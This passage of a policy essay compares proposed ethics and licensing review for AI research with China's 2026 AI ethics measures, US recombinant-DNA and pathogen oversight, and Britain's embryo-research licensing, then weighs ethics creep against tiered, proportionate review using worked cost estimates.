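Companies are setting up ethics committees, including the social platform Soul App, which announced one for AI ethics and governance in June 2026 (澎湃新闻, *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新*, 2026). An announcement can't show whether a committee will reject any projects. Committees must send the government an annual report, but the rules don't require them to publish their decisions. Publishing even the number of projects approved, changed and rejected would let outsiders see whether a committee had rejected any.

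### Public order as an ethical concern

China's measures treat harm to public order as an ethical risk. Some of these harms would worry people in any country. For example, a system that used fake accounts to spread panic during a flood or organised a violent mob could get people killed. If a Chinese university had proposed the covert persuasion experiment on Reddit, these rules would have given the university's ethics committee the power to stop it.

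The list covers the ability to mobilise people, whether or not the system deceives anyone. An app that helped tenants organise against a landlord, or residents protest against a polluting factory, might qualify. CSET says the draft requires committees to confirm that technology doesn't "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", but this is CSET's interpretation. The phrase doesn't appear in the measures, and none of the six criteria mentions public order. But the government bodies that issued the measures also interpret them, and a cautious company committee is unlikely to test how much criticism of the authorities those bodies will accept.

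This makes the second category a poor model for other countries. A narrower version could require review of systems designed to influence people covertly or through invented identities. It would have covered the Reddit bots without giving officials a reason to examine ordinary political organising.

### Penalties

The 2026 measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress, along with other relevant rules. A company that skipped review and misused personal data could clearly face a penalty under data protection law. It is less clear what would happen to a company that skipped review but broke no other rule.

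The 2023 measures prohibit organisations from starting work without approval, forging documents or going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members can face penalties for helping with a forgery, abusing their power or neglecting their duties. Serious cases can lead to civil or criminal liability. However, the organisation is mainly responsible for investigating violations by its own staff. A higher authority investigates when the suspect is the organisation or the person in charge of it.

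### The pilot programme

In May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot to find out how the system works in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the reasons. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that already had national zones for AI development, and each province was to nominate one or two cities.

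The cities' tasks included setting up committees and service centres and reviewing real projects. The programme also aimed to produce more than five technical standards and a database of risk cases. Existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and generative AI served as reference standards, which might give committees a clearer idea of what counts as an ethical risk. On 26 August, MIIT said it was organising review work in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*).

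Provincial authorities had to complete at least three expert re-examinations during the pilot. Three reviews can show that a form is confusing or that a province can't find qualified experts, but they give little evidence of how strict the panels are. A panel that normally refuses one project in ten would still have about a 73% chance of refusing none of the three.

The cities were due to submit summary reports once the pilot ended. MIIT promised publicity, favourable policies and funding for cities that did well, which gives officials a reason to report success. The most useful reports would include projects that committees changed or stopped, and risks that appeared only after approval. MIIT could also send the same application to committees in several cities without telling them. If the committees disagreed, the ministry would know that the criteria need more work.

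## National review bodies for high-risk research as models for frontier AI

China's expert re-examination brings the state into the review of some AI projects before they start. Other governments have done this in biology for decades, and people who want a national body for frontier AI usually borrow from those systems. The main models are American review of genetic engineering, American controls on dangerous pathogens, and Britain's licences for embryo research. They differ most in whom they bind, which matters a great deal for AI because the industry funds its own research.

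### Genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that year and issued guidelines in June 1976, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

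Congress considered a law but could not agree on one. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH's director preferred guidelines, fearing a tangle of local restrictions or an inflexible national law. Scientists followed the guidelines partly out of professional duty and partly because NIH could cut off their funding. At first the guidelines did not bind researchers with other funders. According to the National Academies, they eventually covered every institution that received any federal funding. Companies that took no public money could still ignore them.

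Institutional biosafety committees do most of the work, reviewing experiments at each university or laboratory. A committee needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes how scrutiny rises with the danger. Buying genetically modified mice is exempt. A scientist who creates new ones in basic containment need only notify the committee when the work starts, but needs its approval first if the animals require stronger containment. Making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need for controlling it requires approval from both the committee and NIH's director.

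The RAC loosened these rules as evidence grew that the early fears were exaggerated. In January 1980 NIH relaxed containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. Many scientists working with it no longer had to send NIH the details and could notify their local committee instead (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

The RAC then turned mainly to gene therapy, which it discussed case by case in public. Brown's *Zooming Through Review* describes a panel of 14 scientists and nine public representatives that, under pressure from researchers, stopped individually reviewing trials of familiar kinds. In the mid-1990s NIH changed the committee's job from approving trials to advising on them. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, it then picked about a fifth of the 50 to 100 protocols it received each year for public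 discussion.

NIH ended these reviews in 2019, arguing that they duplicated the work of the Food and Drug Administration, ethics committees and biosafety committees (NIH, 2019). A successor panel discusses new technologies but doesn't review individual trials. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, regretted the loss of the country's highest level of review for novel genetic engineering.

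The committee's record is decent but flawed. In 1983 NIH followed its advice and approved an outdoor test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. A federal court blocked the test the next year because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy trial that the committee had reviewed. Careful public review of the plan had not ensured that anyone was following the results. When NIH asked researchers using similar viruses for their records, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported as the rules required.

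The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), on which comments closed in October, would extend the system to all biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause disease in people. It would also relax the rules by letting one committee member approve many low-risk studies alone, which is currently forbidden. NIH would still have to approve a first request to handle the most dangerous groups of agents under weaker containment, according to the agency's summary of the changes (NIH, 2026).

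An AI board could copy this habit of starting strict and relaxing with experience, but past safety would be weaker evidence of future safety. *E. coli* K-12 is much the same organism from one experiment to the next, whereas a new frontier model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

### Dangerous pathogens

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund both projects, but the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, saw the papers only when they were ready for publication.

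In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the two papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions and hearing new evidence, it supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full. The board had few good options, though the reversal looks weak. It could only advise, nobody had a workable way to give the missing details to legitimate scientists alone, and, most importantly, the viruses already existed.

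The government then tried to review such work at an earlier stage. In 2014 it paused funding for experiments expected to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review. Under this review, NIH would refer a proposal to its parent department, HHS, if the work was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

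By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects for review, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) from GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Researchers changed or dropped parts of three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. According to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, two of the four were projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted.

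The review changed or stopped every project it saw, so it clearly had some effect, but it may not have seen every project it should have. NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported some 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on a separate list of dangerous ones. Most of these were probably not meant to make an agent more dangerous, so four referrals may be about right. But the funder decided what to refer, and HHS had left the term "reasonably anticipated" vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* reports that GAO advised defining the term in 2023, but HHS had still not done so by December 2025. GAO also found that HHS told other officials about risks and safeguards that it didn't disclose to the public, so outsiders can't judge whether four was too few.

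In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that combined the rules for dual-use biology with those for enhanced pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The order also told officials to replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

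### The pathogen rules in late 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turns the suspension into a ban on federal funding. To fall under the ban, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle.

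Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still get federal money, but it goes through several steps:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project could fall into this category.
2. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the institution works with the scientist on a risk-benefit analysis. If the agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a plan to keep it from becoming banned research.
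3. A single national board reviews these documents and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency decides. If it funds the project, the local committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The board may audit up to a quarter of declarations of no such risk. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something that may meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years.

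The 24-hour rule and the audits would suit AI well. The rule deals with surprises, which a plan can't, and the audits give scientists a reason to answer honestly. The board's independence is less convincing. The policy calls the board a third party, but the agencies that fund the research set it up, and its members include officials. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* would instead create a separate agency to review proposed federal funding for such work. A committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, but the bill still needed a vote of the full Senate.

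The policy's deadlines for setting up the board and issuing guidance were in October and November 2026, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place. 刘 reports in the Chinese journal 科技导报 that the suspension is keeping 40 projects on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The same article quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of this research, as worrying that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The main professional society for microbiologists objects that the definitions are broad enough to hold back work on future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

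The ban is also limited to publicly funded research. An institution with federal life-science funding must report dangerous work that others pay for, but an institution without such funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The academics who want to train a model on virology papers could therefore go ahead, even if the model learned to design a more dangerous virus. The rules would apply once somebody proposed to make the virus. The White House plans to have a group of officials monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House has not called for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

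### Embryo research in Britain

Britain regulates embryo research the same way whether a research council, a charity or a company funds it. Since the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, anyone who creates or uses a human embryo in a laboratory has needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and working without one is a crime.

An applicant must show that the research is necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in law, such as understanding infertility or serious disease, and that it has to use human embryos. A research licence covers one project for up to three years, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Most of the HFEA's members, including its chair, must come from outside medicine and embryo research.

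The law also bars anyone from growing an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that is sooner, and the HFEA can't waive this limit. The streak is the first sign of the body's layout and appears at about the last point when an embryo can split into twins. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed the limit in 1984 as a compromise between people who wanted no embryo research and people who wanted few restrictions on it.

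The system has allowed controversial work to go ahead in the open. In 2016 the HFEA licensed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in human embryos, on condition that an ethics committee approved the work first. The team was not allowed to implant the embryos. It published its results the next year. In the US, Congress has since 1996 barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, but no federal law stops a private clinic from doing it. US rules are therefore stricter than Britain's on publicly funded research but looser on the rest, and the new pathogen policy follows the same pattern.

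Even a very clear limit, such as the 14-day rule for embryo research, needs updating as science advances. For its first 25 years the rule barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the US kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. The HFEA has since backed extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can do. Scientists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. These may not meet the law's definition of an embryo, so a voluntary code covers them.

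A fixed legal limit would still be attractive for AI, because neither a company nor its regulator could relax it when a rival got ahead. OpenAI's own framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in that situation. Training compute is as easy to count as days, and the 14-day limit on embryo research is somewhat arbitrary too. But a fixed compute limit would permit more capable models over time, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, whereas embryos develop at the same rate every year.

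### A biosafety committee for AI

Jordan's 2019 paper is the most detailed attempt to copy one of these systems. Jordan argues that biosafety committees are a better model than ordinary ethics committees because they deal with uncertain science and can refer risky projects to a national body.

Each institution would have an AI research committee of at least seven people, including experts in AI and at least one person from the local community. The committee would judge a specific project's risk of harm to people, animals, the environment or national security, but not whether AI research is worthwhile in general. Congress would authorise a federal committee for the hardest cases. Jordan also wants a public register of projects, modelled on clinical trial registers, and a committee member to speak for the AI as AI becomes more capable.

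The committees would sort AI systems into four risk groups, according to how badly a system could interfere with people's welfare or decision-making and whether a remedy exists. Group 1 includes software that adapts a game to its player. Group 2 includes diagnostic software that could erode doctors' skills, and group 3 includes machines that people bond with emotionally. Group 4 is for superintelligent systems that could copy themselves beyond human control. A project in group 1 would normally need only a notice to the local committee, while the most serious projects in groups 3 and 4 would also need federal review.

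Of the five invented projects used earlier to compare triggers, this scheme would handle the companion chatbot best, because emotional attachment is one of the scheme's main concerns. It would probably send the unsupervised emailing agent to the federal committee for advice, since the agent acts on an open network among people who are not in the study. It is less clear about a general-purpose model, which belongs in several groups at once because it can correct spelling, comfort a lonely teenager and explain how to grow a pathogen. Biologists, by contrast, can assign a virus to a risk group because they know roughly what it does.

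Jordan does treat dual-use work separately and would, where possible, send the federal committee systems that someone could turn into weapons. Researchers would have to declare any dual use on the application form. That could catch the virology project if the academics filled it in honestly.

Jordan would exempt researchers from review if they buy a commercial AI system to study its characteristics. That exemption was harmless in 2019, but today it could cover a team that gives a purchased agent an email account and watches what it does.

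### Proposals for a licence

Other proposals start with a national body. Jordan cites another of Ryan Calo's ideas, a Federal Robotics Commission for research on "software that can harm", but doubts that a single body could handle the number of projects. Later proposals mostly avoid this problem by covering only the largest models.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, described licensing the release of frontier models, and perhaps their development, as one way to enforce safety standards. They warned that licensing could slow useful work and give established companies too much influence over the rules.

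Senators then put forward their own versions, none of which Congress has passed. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline in 2023, and Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published another in 2024. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would fine a company at least $1 million a day for releasing a model outside a government testing programme.

| Proposal | Who would review | Main powers | Threshold |
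|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2019 | Local committees and a federal one | Approve research before it starts | Risk group and setting |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | A new independent body | License and audit developers | Sophisticated general-purpose models and some high-risk uses |
| Romney and colleagues, 2024 | A new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body | Require notice of large training runs and license release | 10^26 operations, for general-purpose models or those meant for certain dangerous fields |
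| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Department of Energy | Test models and bar release outside the programme | 10^26 operations |

The hypothetical training run, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is large enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but falls below both American numerical thresholds. The virology project falls below them by a much wider margin. A licence for large training runs would therefore need a companion rule for small projects that deliberately build or measure a dangerous ability. The pathogen policy offers an inexpensive model, in which every team declares whether its work does this and the board audits a sample. A law would have to impose this duty on AI teams, since many of them have no grant to lose.

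### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison between biosafety and AI review is weakest on physical containment. A biosafety committee can require sealed rooms, filtered air and a locked freezer, and the effect of each is roughly known. A model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so the laboratory may not notice. In this respect a model is more like the H5N1 papers than the H5N1 virus, and American reviewers never found a good way to contain the papers. AI does have one advantage, because a stolen frontier model needs a lot of expensive hardware to do much harm, while an escaped virus can multiply in any host it infects.

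The RAC's power came from public funding, as does the new pathogen board's. Only the British model would bind a frontier company, because it makes it a crime to do the work without a licence. An American-style committee for frontier AI would therefore need a similar licensing law behind it.

Delay also matters more in AI. A 90-day review is tolerable for a five-year virology project, but it would nearly double the wait for the hypothetical large run, which would take about 104 days on 10,000 chips. The company could apply while it was still preparing the data, and it would usually have other uses for the chips. If it had none and paid $2 an hour for each chip, 90 idle days would cost about $43 million. Ninety days would be far too long for a change to a model that is already running, so the board would have to approve a range of permitted changes in advance and require the company to report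 anything outside it immediately.

The RAC could discuss gene therapy in public because the plans contained few dangerous secrets. A frontier board would read about unreleased products and, in cases like the recent cryptographic discoveries, about weaknesses that criminals would pay for. Jordan points out that public registers of drug trials coexist with trade secrets, which suggests a board could at least publish who applied, for what kind of model, and the result. The pathogen board must at minimum report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. GAO's complaints about HHS show that officials can disclose too little when they decide for themselves how much to add.

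Independent experts are hard to find in any small field, and they may not agree. When GAO asked eight specialists whether gain-of-function research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments, they split four to four, despite decades of work. The shortage is worse in AI because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them or own shares in them. Governments can recruit some experts, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done to test models with the companies' agreement. But a board with the power to refuse a licence would need such people permanently, and companies would keep trying to hire them.

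### Why AI might be easier to oversee

In 2019 the US had 1,362 registered biosafety committees, by Jordan's count, each responsible for many experiments. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a national board could know each one, read every major plan in full and station somebody on site. No pathogen regulator could do this for every laboratory that handles a virus.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, enough for more than 10,000 American homes. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers would all have records of a run that size. Altering a flu virus is easier to hide because it takes one well-equipped laboratory that looks like any other from outside.

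This visibility helps only with the largest projects. An inspector can see that a data centre is busy but not what it is computing, so the board would still need access to the company's records. Nobody would notice the virology project, so visibility is almost no help to a board that oversees hazardous research in general.

### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Critics of licensing suspect that it would mainly protect companies that already have licences, which is a fair suspicion when the head of a leading company asks for the rule. But the application itself is unlikely to keep competitors out. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for the hypothetical run would cost about $50 million, and a company that can afford that can also afford to prepare a long application.

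Delay and discretion are more serious problems. An established company can sell its existing model while it waits for an answer, but a new one may run out of money. Reviewers who trained at the leading companies may also regard those companies' methods as the only safe ones. Parliament limited people with a professional interest to a minority of the HFEA's members, partly to avoid this kind of problem. An AI board could do the same, answer by a fixed deadline, and judge only whether a model is dangerous, not whether the market needs it.

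The other common objection is that developers would go elsewhere, and there is a precedent. According to the Institute of Medicine's timeline, an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel in 1980. Officials later censured the researcher for misleading regulators, and NIH withdrew its funding. The threat of losing NIH money did not prevent the experiments, but the penalty made an example of somebody who wanted to keep working in the US.

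A frontier company can't move abroad as easily as a single scientist can, because it needs data centres, electricity and hundreds of specialists. It would also want to keep its American customers. If the law required a licence to sell a model as well as to train one, the company would gain little by moving its training abroad, and foreign competitors would need the same licence. The rule would have much less effect on a foreign developer that lets anyone download its model for free.

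## Keeping review proportionate

Any system that reviews many AI projects will spend most of its time on harmless ones, because dangerous projects are rare and seldom look dangerous on a form. Ethics committees have had this problem for decades. Their reviews became more burdensome without good evidence that they became more protective, and people have tried several ways to fix that.

### How ethics creep happens

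*Ethics Creep* (Haggerty, 2004) describes two trends that Haggerty saw as a member of a Canadian ethics committee. Committees were taking on new kinds of activity and regulating the activities they already covered more closely. Haggerty argued that following the rules increasingly differed from acting ethically, and compared academics with journalists, who gather the same kinds of information without asking a committee.

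*Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research* gives a British example of closer regulation. Social scientists could once skip committee review if their project raised no significant ethical issues. A revised framework removed that option and exempted only work based entirely on public data. For AI, that is close to the worst exemption to keep, because it let the face-analysis project go ahead without review.

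Extending review to hazardous biology models adds protection where there was little, so it isn't creep. Gold and Purves's environmental questions come much closer to creep, since they would send a student's bird classifier to a committee.

Review requirements creep up mostly because committees are blamed for approving harmful studies but not for delaying useful ones. If a participant dies in an approved study, investigators will ask why the committee approved it, but if a committee delays a useful study for a year, the patients who would have benefited don't know who they are, and nobody complains for them. Each extra demand therefore protects the reviewer, whether or not it protects anyone else. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for open debate in universities, describes committee members who make researchers plan for the worst conceivable event, however unlikely.

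American regulators strengthened this incentive. According to IFP, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their committee, HHS suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities between 1998 and 2002. Inspectors focused largely on small procedural lapses, such as missing documentation, so universities hired compliance staff to produce it. The Michigan checklist case later gave hospitals another reason to be careful.

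The psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten tried to find out whether a hospital's questionnaire for bipolar disorder worked. Documenting compliance with the ethics committee's demands would have taken hundreds of hours, so his team of four doctors gave up. As far as he knows, the hospital still uses the questionnaire and still doesn't know whether it works. Meyer's argument about A/B tests applies here too, because nobody needed permission to keep using an untested tool.

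Inside an AI company, reviewers usually have more incentive to approve a launch than to delay it. They hear about delays from colleagues and investors, while any harm from the launch may fall on people outside the company. A remedy for overcautious university committees, such as a short deadline, could therefore make a company's launch review worse.

### What delay and inconsistency cost

The best evidence that ethics committees are inconsistent comes from sending the same study to many of them. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two studies reviewed this way and cites an earlier example, a genetic study of cystic fibrosis. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports on a hospital improvement study that went to many committees.

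| Study | Committees | How their responses differed |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies of vulnerable people | 35 | From 0 to 139 days to a final decision, with a median of 38.5 |
| Genetics of cystic fibrosis | 31 | 24 gave it full review and 7 expedited it |
| Hospital improvement | 14 | 12 expedited it and 2 held a full meeting; 11 sites required documented consent |

Some variation is reasonable, since committees know their own patients and local laws. But it is hard to see why the same genetic study would pose minimal risk at seven institutions and need a full meeting at 24 others. A review of 52 studies, cited by IFP, attributed such differences more to local habits and interpretations than to risk.

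Committees cause only part of the delay. In the hospital improvement study, local researchers took 45 days to submit the project, perhaps because the rules were unclear, and committees then took 14 days on average to approve it. Measuring only the committees' time would have missed about three quarters of the wait.

Some delays are much longer. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from the first planning call to approval by a central committee was 216 days. IFP describes a project on stored tissue samples that took two and a half years. The university made the researchers use its own application writer, who took six months to produce a first draft. An independent committee that later saw the plan said the project would probably have been exempt, and that the determination would have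 cost $1,105 and taken about a week. The fee is less than 0.2% of a year's funding under a typical large NIH grant, so it matters far less than the lost time. However, an advocate of reform picked this case, and it is surely extreme.

The highest estimates of the harm from delays are measured in deaths. IFP mentions one calculation that delays to a heart attack trial published in 1988 led to several thousand deaths. Such figures depend on guesses about how quickly doctors would have adopted the treatment. Few AI projects could do that much good, but delaying a tool that finds security flaws before criminals do could also cause serious harm.

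Committees may also spend their time on the wrong things. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study of 104 reviews at ten American medical institutions. The committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits. An AI committee could make the same mistake by correcting the wording of a model's documentation without asking what the model can do.

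### What committees prevent

Nobody knows how much harm ethics committees prevent. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two agencies overseeing American committees had never assessed how well the committees protect people, partly because no validated way to measure it exists. One of the agencies, OHRP, aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would take more than 400 years to visit all 1,800 or so organisations that run a committee. Officials have since consulted experts on measuring effectiveness but have not adopted a new method.

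Researchers haven't filled the gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* examined 198 papers on ethics review. About three quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants, whom review is meant to protect.

This ignorance doesn't show that committees are useless. Some of their effect is invisible, because researchers who know a committee will read their plan may drop the worst ideas before writing them down. Even Heterodox Academy accepts that committees have surely prevented unnecessary harm. *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff* reports that both groups viewed ethics review positively overall, though its sample was small. The Zurich committee identified the main problems with the Reddit experiment seven months before it began.

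Defenders of ethics review can fairly add that applicants cause many of the delays. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) report in *Chat-IRB?* that, in their own experience, applications are often inconsistent or missing documents, and researchers can be slow to answer questions.

So there is a decent case for keeping committees, but none for assuming that twice as much review prevents twice as much harm.

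### Remedies already tried

The 2018 revision of the Common Rule exempted more low-risk studies and ended yearly review for many others. In its 2011 proposals, HHS reasoned that once participants have finished a study's procedures, the remaining risks are mainly to privacy, so committees could spend their time on more dangerous work. But an exemption saves little time if researchers must spend months proving that they qualify. The stored-samples project took two and a half years, even though projects of its kind normally get exempt or expedited review.

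HHS now wants to widen the exemptions and make trivial protocol changes easier. The Israeli science site Hayadan reports that the department admits some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the rules differently. Gill (2026) objects in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that the plan would also redefine undue influence, meaning improper pressure on people to take part. As of early October 2026, HHS had not published the full wording, so it was too early to tell which studies would escape review.

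Using a single ethics review for multi-site studies has had mixed results. In a flu vaccine trial that IFP describes, hospitals that handed over their review got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others. They also reported higher initial costs, and some still did parts of the review themselves. Pearce cites later research which found that the policy had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it".

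Pearce's most encouraging example is the "Real-Time IRB", in which researchers attend the committee's meeting and correct their plan during it. Average turnaround fell from 63 days to 18.8. The meeting takes more of everyone's time, but it replaces weeks of letters. This approach would suit AI teams, who can often change a test or an access rule in minutes.

Britain's health service sends studies with no material ethical issues to a small subcommittee for proportionate review. The subcommittee aims to answer within 21 days, compared with up to 60 for a full committee, and can refer a study to a full committee if it finds something serious. The target covers only speed, so meeting it doesn't prove that subcommittees catch as many problems as full committees do.

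Stem-cell research has the most developed system of tiered review. Under the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, routine work with existing cell lines needs no specialist review. Some projects need only a report to the oversight committee, while others, such as creating human embryos for research, need full specialist review. A few are prohibited, including transferring an embryo model made from stem cells into a uterus. The guidelines are voluntary, and the society revises them as the science changes, as it did in 2021 and 2025. China's simplified procedure for AI projects is a cruder form of tiered review.

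### Choices for an AI review

An AI review could start with a one-page form of yes-or-no questions about whether the project exposes outsiders to risk, could be seriously misused, or involves systems that act without a person's approval. Somebody outside the team should read the answers. If every answer is no and the team's description of the project fits those answers, the team could start within days.

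If projects are approved by default when a committee misses its deadline, the committee bears the consequences of its own delay. The EU's rules for real-world testing already work this way in most member states. But an overloaded committee would then approve projects it had no time to read. Default approval therefore makes sense only for projects that have passed the screen. If a committee misses the deadline for a high-risk project, the project should go to another committee.

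Committees could also publish short, anonymised rulings for others to reuse. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that committees usually lack a searchable record of their past decisions, which slows them down and makes them inconsistent. A ruling that image classifiers trained on public photographs of wildlife need no review would settle the question for hundreds of student projects. A ruling can describe a type of project without naming the model, which matters because companies would object to publishing details of unreleased products.

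American researchers usually have no formal way to appeal an ethics committee's decision. In *Accommodating Ethical Review*, Haggerty (2005) thought that a better appeals process would help correct the contradictory and sometimes absurd decisions of Canadian committees, but would also add another layer of bureaucracy. To limit that bureaucracy, one experienced member of a different committee could decide each appeal from the documents within two weeks. Outsiders whom a project might harm should also be able to appeal, because appeals from researchers alone would only loosen the rules.

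Every rule should also have an expiry date. Committees add requirements after a scandal and rarely remove them, because whoever removes one will be blamed if something goes wrong. If a requirement lapses after two years unless someone renews it, the people who want to keep it have to show what it has caught. The Common Rule has a weak form of this, since HHS must reconsider every eight years which studies are eligible for expedited review. That interval is long for AI, given that GPT-3 didn't exist eight years ago.

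### A worked comparison

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an organisation has 1,000 AI projects a year, of which 20 are seriously flawed. Full review takes 10 hours per project and catches 90% of the flawed ones. Reviewing everything would take 10,000 hours and catch 18 of the 20 flawed projects.

The alternative is a half-hour screen for every project, which sends 150 of them to full review, including 16 of the 20 flawed ones. Screening takes 500 hours and the full reviews take 1,500, for a total of 2,000. Full review catches 90% of those 16 flawed projects, or about 14.

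Compared with full review, the tiered system saves 8,000 hours and misses 3.6 more flawed projects on average, so full review takes about 2,200 extra hours for each additional flawed project it catches. Whether that time is well spent depends on how much harm a flawed project does. The table assumes that an hour of review costs $100 and that catching a flawed project prevents all its harm.

| Average harm per missed project | Full review: time plus harm | Tiered review: time plus harm | Better choice |
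|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | Tiered |
| $222,000 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | Equal |
| $1 million | $3 million | $5.8 million | Full |
| $10 million | $21 million | $56.2 million | Full |

Including the cost of delay raises the break-even point for full review. Reviewing every project in full would delay 980 harmless projects, compared with 134 under the tiered system. If each delay costs $2,000, full review is worthwhile only when the average missed project does at least about $690,000 of harm.

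The average can mislead if the harms are very unequal. Suppose 19 of the flawed projects would each do $100,000 of harm and the last would do $50 million. Full review of everything would then cost $6.2 million in time and expected harm, and the tiered system would cost $14.7 million, mostly because the screen might miss the worst project. But if a trigger always sent such projects to full review, the tiered cost would fall to $5.7 million, the lowest of the three. A short screen is safe only if it very rarely misses the worst cases, so adding a few clear triggers for catastrophic harm is better than lengthening the whole form.

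Many organisations don't have time to review every project in full. With 2,000 hours and no screen, the committee could review 200 projects picked at random and would catch between three and four flawed ones on average. With the screen, it would catch four times as many in the same time.

The example assumes that the screen finds 80% of flawed projects, but in practice someone would have to measure that rate. One way is to screen test applications with known flaws, which is one of the methods GAO suggests for judging committees. Screening 50 of them would take 25 hours and would normally measure the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points, provided the screeners couldn't tell which applications were fake. By comparison, giving full review to a random 85 of the 850 projects that the screen let through would take 850 hours and have only about a 31% chance of finding any of the four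 flawed projects among the 850.

A committee should also track its own delays and how often applicants win appeals. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes a committee in Thailand that developed its own measures of how its panels perform, so a committee can do this without a national programme.

### Using AI to reduce the work

In the preprint *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose language models built specifically for ethics committees. Developers would train each model on material such as the committee's past decisions and connect it to local rules and policies. It would check applications for gaps and contradictions, draft a preliminary analysis and compare the project with earlier ones. People would still make the difficult judgments and the final decisions. A committee could run a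 smaller open model on its own servers to keep applications confidential.

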